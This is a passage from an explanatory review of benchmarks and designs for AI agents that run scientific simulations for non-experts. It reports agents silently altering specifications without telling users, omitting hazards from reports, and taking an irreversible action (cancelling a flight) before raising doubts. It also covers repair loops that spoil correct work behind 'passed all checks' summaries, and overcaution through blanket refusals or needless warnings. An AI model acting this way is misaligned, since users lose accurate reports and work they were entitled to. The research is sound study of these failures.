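A missing number can also change the kind of behaviour a simulation shows. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of flow past a cylinder, which depends on the Reynolds number, Re = UD/ν, where U is the flow speed, D the diameter and ν the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. For a rod 1 cm thick in water, ν is about 10⁻⁶ square metres per second. A current of 1 millimetre per second gives Re = 10, and the water closes smoothly behind the rod. At 10 centimetres per second, Re is 1,000, and the rod sheds about two pairs of swirls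 every second, which push it from side to side. An agent that assumed the slower current would report no sideways force.

Telling an agent to ask doesn't ensure that it asks about everything important. When Lie and colleagues asked JutulGPT, running on GPT-5.2, for their reservoir model, they told it to consult the user on important decisions and state all its assumptions. It asked about porosity, viscosities, densities, starting conditions and wells, and proposed a default with a short reason for each. The user rejected the constant porosity it proposed and chose one that varied randomly. But the agent never asked about compressibility, and its unlogged default for that value later made the rebuilt model behave very differently from the original.

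An agent has to guess more when the description is shorter. When a fresh agent rebuilt the same model from a one-paragraph summary, it also moved some of the wells and changed the shape of the rock layers, which altered the pore volume and therefore the amount of water the simulation injected. Most users' requests contain less detail than that summary.

Lie and colleagues suggest that the agent keep a checklist of the choices a configuration leaves to defaults, and either log each one or ask the user to confirm it. This would have exposed the compressibility setting, but a non-expert still wouldn't have known whether to accept it.

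### How often agents ask about what is missing

SciConvBench adapts complete problems from textbooks and simulation benchmarks, removing necessary information from 570 of them and adding contradictions to another 572. The agent could ask one question per turn for up to 11 turns before it had to write a full specification. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user. It answered only from the complete version of the problem, and replied "make a reasonable assumption" if that version didn't contain the answer.

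Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the results. Under the strictest score, a case counts as a success only if the final specification resolves every planted problem, keeps the user's aim, and is based on questions the agent actually asked. The table gives this score for the best model on each type of case.

| Field | Missing information: GPT-5.2 | Missing information: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Contradictions: GPT-5.2 | Contradictions: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
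|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid mechanics | 28.5% | 13.9% | 51.0% | 65.2% |
| Solid mechanics | 38.2% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 91.8% |
| Materials science | 66.2% | 52.3% | 47.1% | 61.5% |
| Partial differential equations | 72.1% | 63.9% | 42.5% | 86.3% |

The paper's abstract gives 52.7 per cent as the best result for missing information in fluid mechanics, but the main text gives this figure as GPT-5.2's overall score. Skill at clarifying everyday requests doesn't fully carry over to scientific ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved 86.1 per cent of cases from a general test of ambiguous questions, but no more than 65.6 per cent in any of the four scientific fields in the same comparison.

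Agents also reached the right specification without telling the user that anything had been wrong. In the paper, this happened on average in 8.2 per cent of cases with missing information and 14.7 per cent of cases with contradictions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a correct specification for 31.5 per cent of the contradictory differential-equation problems, but raised none of the contradictions with the user.

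One request was for steady heat flow through a slab but supplied the equation for a temperature that changes over time, ∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x². Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about the slab's length and the temperatures at its ends, then dropped the time term without saying so. This repair matches the benchmark's reference, but a real user might have wanted to know how long the slab takes to heat up.

The agents did worst at resolving gaps in the numerical settings and the choice of solver. GPT-5.2 resolved 17.3 per cent of these gaps by asking, compared with 55.0 per cent of gaps in the geometry. The benchmark's main limitation as a guide to lay use is that its simulated user had the full specification, including the technical parts, whereas a non-expert couldn't have answered most of the numerical questions.

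One request, for example, was for the depth of water after a hydraulic jump, where fast, shallow water abruptly becomes slow and deep. It specified Bernoulli's equation, which assumes no energy is lost, although a jump loses a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed this out and asked how to account for the loss. The simulated user told it to use the momentum equation instead, an answer few non-experts could have given.

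The choice matters here. The water arrives 0.4 metres deep at 6 metres per second. With F² = V²/(gy₁) ≈ 9.17, the momentum equation gives

y₂ = (y₁/2)(√(1 + 8F²) − 1) ≈ 1.53 metres

Bernoulli's equation keeps the energy per unit weight at about 2.23 metres and gives a depth of 2.17 metres, which is 42 per cent too large. An agent that simply followed the instruction would have returned this depth without an error message.

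### Questions a non-expert can answer

Non-expert users generally know what they want to find out, how big the object is, what it is made of, what they can spend and what must never happen. They usually can't choose the equations, judge whether an approximation is acceptable, or set a mesh and a tolerance. An agent can sometimes settle a technical decision by asking the user about the facts it depends on.

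| Technical decision | What the agent could ask |
|---|---|
| Fixed temperature or no heat flow at the end of the bar | Is the far end attached to something that keeps it cool, or wrapped in insulation? |
| Reynolds number | How fast does the water move on an ordinary day, and during a flood? |
| Paired or unpaired t-test | Do both lists of blood pressures come from the same five people? |
| Bernoulli's equation or the momentum equation | Nothing useful; this needs an expert |
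| Compressible or incompressible fluids | Nothing useful; this needs an expert |

Other decisions depend on the user's priorities, and for these the agent can ask about consequences. In the lamp workshop example, the agent has to model the contract for 30 lamps either as a hard constraint or as a penalty in the objective, and if it uses a penalty, it has to choose the size. The owner can't make that technical choice, so the agent could ask a question the owner can answer, such as "Making 29 lamps instead of 30 would earn you $20 more this week. What would happen if you made only 29?"

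The agent models the contract according to the owner's answer. If the customer would leave, the contract is a hard constraint. If the customer would charge $50 for each missing lamp, the best plan still contains 30 lamps, because replacing a lamp with clocks adds only $20. If the charge is $15, the best plan is 20 lamps and 60 clocks, with a profit of $2,600 − $150 = $2,450, slightly more than the $2,400 from keeping the contract.

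The agent can also run the alternatives before it asks. If two boundary conditions give nearly the same temperature, it can pick one and state the assumption. If they give 62.5 and 100 °C, the question is worth asking. This would reduce the number of questions, which matters because GPT-5.2 used up all its turns in 17.6 per cent of the SciConvBench cases with missing information.

Asking the user about consequences works only for choices that depend on what the user wants. Whether water loses energy in a hydraulic jump is a question of physics, so the agent has to find the answer in a reliable source or pass the question to an expert.

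### Knowing when not to act

Sometimes an agent should stop even though it could continue. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks, such as managing files, changing travel bookings and sending payments. In each pair, the agent should complete an ordinary task, but refuse or ask for clarification on a version with one change that makes it wrong to proceed.

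In 166 pairs, the agent can recognise the problem from the request or the list of tools before it acts. A detail might be missing, an instruction ambiguous, two conditions incompatible, the action too risky, or a necessary tool absent. In the other 97, the problem emerges only during the work, when a tool fails, two sources conflict or a new risk appears.

The ordinary tasks are there because an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score on the others. An agent scores only if it handles both halves of a pair correctly, so one that always refuses or never refuses gets zero. An agent that guesses, going ahead with probability p whatever the task, gets both halves right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25 per cent.

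| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Stopped when it should | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Among the others, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got both halves right in 53.4 per cent of pairs, GPT-5.5 in 52.5, GPT-5.4 in 48.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 36.9 and GPT-4o in 33.0. A test that measured only completed tasks would have ranked Gemini 3 Flash above both leaders. Completing the ordinary task also didn't predict stopping on its partner, and the correlation was slightly negative on average.

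The type of problem mattered more than when it appeared. The models averaged 67 per cent on pairs with a missing tool but only 28 per cent on those with conflicting evidence, such as a document dated 2024 in one record and 2025 in another. Of these categories, conflicting evidence is also the most similar to a modelling error that leaves traces in the data. When the problem arose during the work, the agent had received the relevant tool output and carried on in 74 per cent of its failures. Ríos-García and colleagues similarly found that scientific agents left contradictions unresolved.

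An agent should resolve its doubts before the first step it can't reverse. Seven models cancelled a flight before they pointed out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In scientific work, a wrong simulation wastes only computing time if someone catches it, but an order for materials based on the result may be impossible to undo.

AgentAbstain has no scientific modelling tasks, and newer models have come out since it was run. Its tasks also contain a sign of the problem for the agent to notice, whereas nothing in the request or the solver's output pointed to the missing density in the furnace simulation.

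### Designs for calling an expert

An agent needs a signal to hand a task over to a person, and a silent error doesn't produce one by itself. Three proposals from 2026 handle this differently: *Agent-MD* (Wang, Yin and colleagues), *AutoSAM* (Abulawi, Ndum and colleagues), and *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov).

| Design | Who the expert is | What they see | What triggers the call |
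|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-MD | The researcher who approved the simulations | The event, with the relevant results, errors and file history | Fixed rules can't decide what to do next |
| AutoSAM | A reactor specialist | A readable list of all the values for the simulation | Nothing; the review comes before every input file |
| Medvedev and colleagues' proposal | A scientist who can read formal proofs | The assumptions and the conclusion, but not the steps between | A program has accepted the proof |

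Agent-MD manages long molecular simulations, in this case of how clay dries as the humidity falls. Fixed code runs each simulation in segments, tests whether the amount of water has settled, and decides whether to continue. It requests a review if:

- the results settle in an unusual way
- the records disagree about where a file came from
- a failure has no known cause
- a decision needs interpretation
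- a finished batch was due for review

A language model, GPT-5.5, can make the first assessment, but it may change only one setting, the length of the next segment. Riskier decisions go to a person, as does any case where the model gives no valid answer.

Only one of the 15 simulated conditions needed a review. The code had stopped a run early because it counted 42.1 million steps from the previous humidity level along with the 18 million at the current one. In a later test, GPT-5.5 received the evidence without the solution and correctly diagnosed this fault. It also diagnosed an earlier one, in which a file that looked complete came from an abandoned trial. Wang and colleagues point out that two cases are too few to establish how reliable such diagnoses are.

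An error in the physics could get past these rules. The simulation sets the vapour pressure by multiplying the humidity by the saturation pressure, which is about 1.0 kilopascal for the simplified water model it uses and about 3.5 kilopascals for real water at the same temperature. If someone had entered the textbook value for real water, a run labelled 10 per cent humidity would in effect have been at 35 per cent. The amount of water could still have settled normally, in which case nobody would have received a call.

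AutoSAM avoids this problem by scheduling the review in advance. It reads a reactor's design documents and collects the values in a plain-text file, where it flags missing data and labels the values it has assumed. A specialist can correct this file before the agent turns it into input for SAM, a simulator of reactor cooling. The specialist also has to look for omissions, because the system extracted only about 88 per cent of the information in the text of PDFs. A lay user could compare a pipe's length with the drawing, but probably wouldn't notice a missing heat-transfer setting.

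The third proposal reduces what the expert has to read. The agent writes its argument in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof, and a scientist reviews only the assumptions and the conclusion. Medvedev and colleagues tried this on four small problems with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and both models got all four right. The proofs were 115 to 428 lines long, and the reviewer had to read 16 to 97 of those lines. Human review took up to six rounds to reach an acceptable version.

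One of the problems was how long a cup of coffee takes to cool from 90 to 60 °C. If the coffee loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the room, and the room is at 20 °C, the time is

t = (1/k) ln((90 − 20)/(60 − 20)) ≈ 0.56/k

Lean can confirm that this follows from the assumption. It can't determine the cooling rate k, which depends on the cup. With k = 0.04 per minute the answer is 14 minutes, and with k = 0.02 it is 28. It also can't check whether the assumption holds for an open cup, which loses heat through evaporation as well. This division of labour is sensible for a scientist, but Medvedev and colleagues expect reviewers to be fluent in Lean or a similar language. A non-expert would need a translation into everyday language, which could be wrong.

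All three designs assume that an expert is available, but the clinic manager with a staff rota may not have one. A company that offers such an agent could employ reviewers, but it would have to decide which requests they see. Reviewing everything, as Keane and colleagues recommend for clinical analyses, needs no trigger but takes an expert's time on every request. Reviewing a random tenth would catch at most a tenth of the silent errors, although it would let the company estimate how common they are. The company could also call an expert, without first having to detect an error, whenever a wrong answer would have serious consequences or another reasonable assumption would substantially change the result.

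### When another repair does harm

An agent can also check its own work and revise it until the check passes, instead of calling anyone. Such repairs can turn crashes into silent errors, as earlier sections described, and can also spoil correct work. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied these loops with small, older models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama families, on mathematics, coding and tool-use tasks.

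In one test with 300 problems, 45 per cent of the answers were right at first and 87 per cent after two rounds of repair. From the third round, the researchers deliberately gave the model a prompt that didn't suit the task, and by the sixth round only 12 per cent of the answers were right. Because this was a stress test, it is weak evidence of how often repairs go wrong in ordinary use, but it shows that good results in early rounds don't guarantee good results later.

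Whether another repair is worthwhile depends on how likely the current version is to be right. Let b be that probability, α the chance that a repair fixes a wrong version, and β the chance that it breaks a right one. The expected change in b is

(1 − b)α − bβ

This is positive only if b is below α/(α + β). Suppose repairs fix 30 per cent of wrong models and break 10 per cent of right ones. The limit is then 0.3/0.4, or 75 per cent. Another repair to a model that is already 90 per cent likely to be right lowers that probability to 84 per cent.

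The researchers built a stopping rule on this formula and tested it with Qwen2.5-3B on 500 school mathematics problems, again with the unsuitable prompt. Without repair, 70.0 per cent of the answers were right. Five rounds of repair reduced this to 11.6 per cent. With the rule, 72.2 per cent were right, but the difference from no repair could be due to chance. With a suitable prompt, five rounds raised the share of right answers from 74.0 to 87.5 per cent, compared with 84.5 per cent under the rule, so stopping early can also leave fewer answers right.

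The rule needs estimates of α and β, which the researchers obtained from up to 300 examples with known answers. A developer could collect such examples for a common type of problem, but a user with a single request could not. The rule also needs a checker that can tell right answers from wrong ones. With Llama-3-8B, whose votes hardly distinguished them, the share of right answers fell from 80.3 to 22.3 per cent under the rule.

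A simpler safeguard worked better in that case. The agent keeps its earlier version unless the new one gets at least five more of the checker's eight votes, and this left 79.3 per cent of the answers right. Agents could apply the same idea to modelling by saving every version and listing what each repair changed. If a repair removed the contract from the workshop's model, the owner would see that in the list, but not in a report that the model "passed all checks after three repairs". In the tests with 500 problems, about a quarter of the damaging repairs won a majority of the checker's votes.

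### Getting an agent to state its doubts

An agent may notice a weakness in the data but leave it out of the report because nothing prompted it to mention it. Chen and Arifuzzaman tested this with 33 data-preparation tasks in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*. The data contained hazards such as mixed units, gaps in coverage, and a list of companies that excluded those that had failed. Agents received separate scores for mentioning these hazards and for getting the right values.

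Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned 74 per cent of the relevant hazards when it worked in a plain loop of tool calls. This rose to 90 per cent when it was prompted to plan its goals, inputs and expected outputs first and to check its answer before finishing. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned 85 per cent without these steps. On hazards with no hint in the prompt, Haiku's rate rose from 57 to 74 per cent. The planning and checking prompts contained no task-specific instructions, so Haiku could evidently recognise many of the hazards it had previously left out.

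Its average score for the tasks also rose, from 0.71 to 0.90. Chen and Arifuzzaman attribute 57 per cent of the gain to planning before the work and 48 per cent to software that accepted answers in a slightly wrong format. Checking answers and then trying to correct them added only 6 per cent, and the tasks that got worse took away about 10 per cent.

The approach didn't help two weaker models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini. The plain loop also missed some hazards more often than others. In it, Haiku and Sonnet almost always mentioned problems with units, but Haiku missed all 18 cases where the documentation didn't match the format of the data, and Sonnet missed 18 of 19.

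The rate counts only hazards that were actually present, so an agent that attached every possible warning to every report would score 100 per cent. AgentAbstain closes the same loophole with paired tasks. Unnecessary warnings do more harm to non-experts, who can't tell which ones matter and may come to ignore them all.

A warning about an assumption is more useful to non-experts if it includes how the assumption affects the result. The owner of the metal bar learns very little from "Boundary condition assumed", but would know to check the far end after reading "The middle is at 62.5 °C if something cools the far end, and 100 °C if it is insulated."
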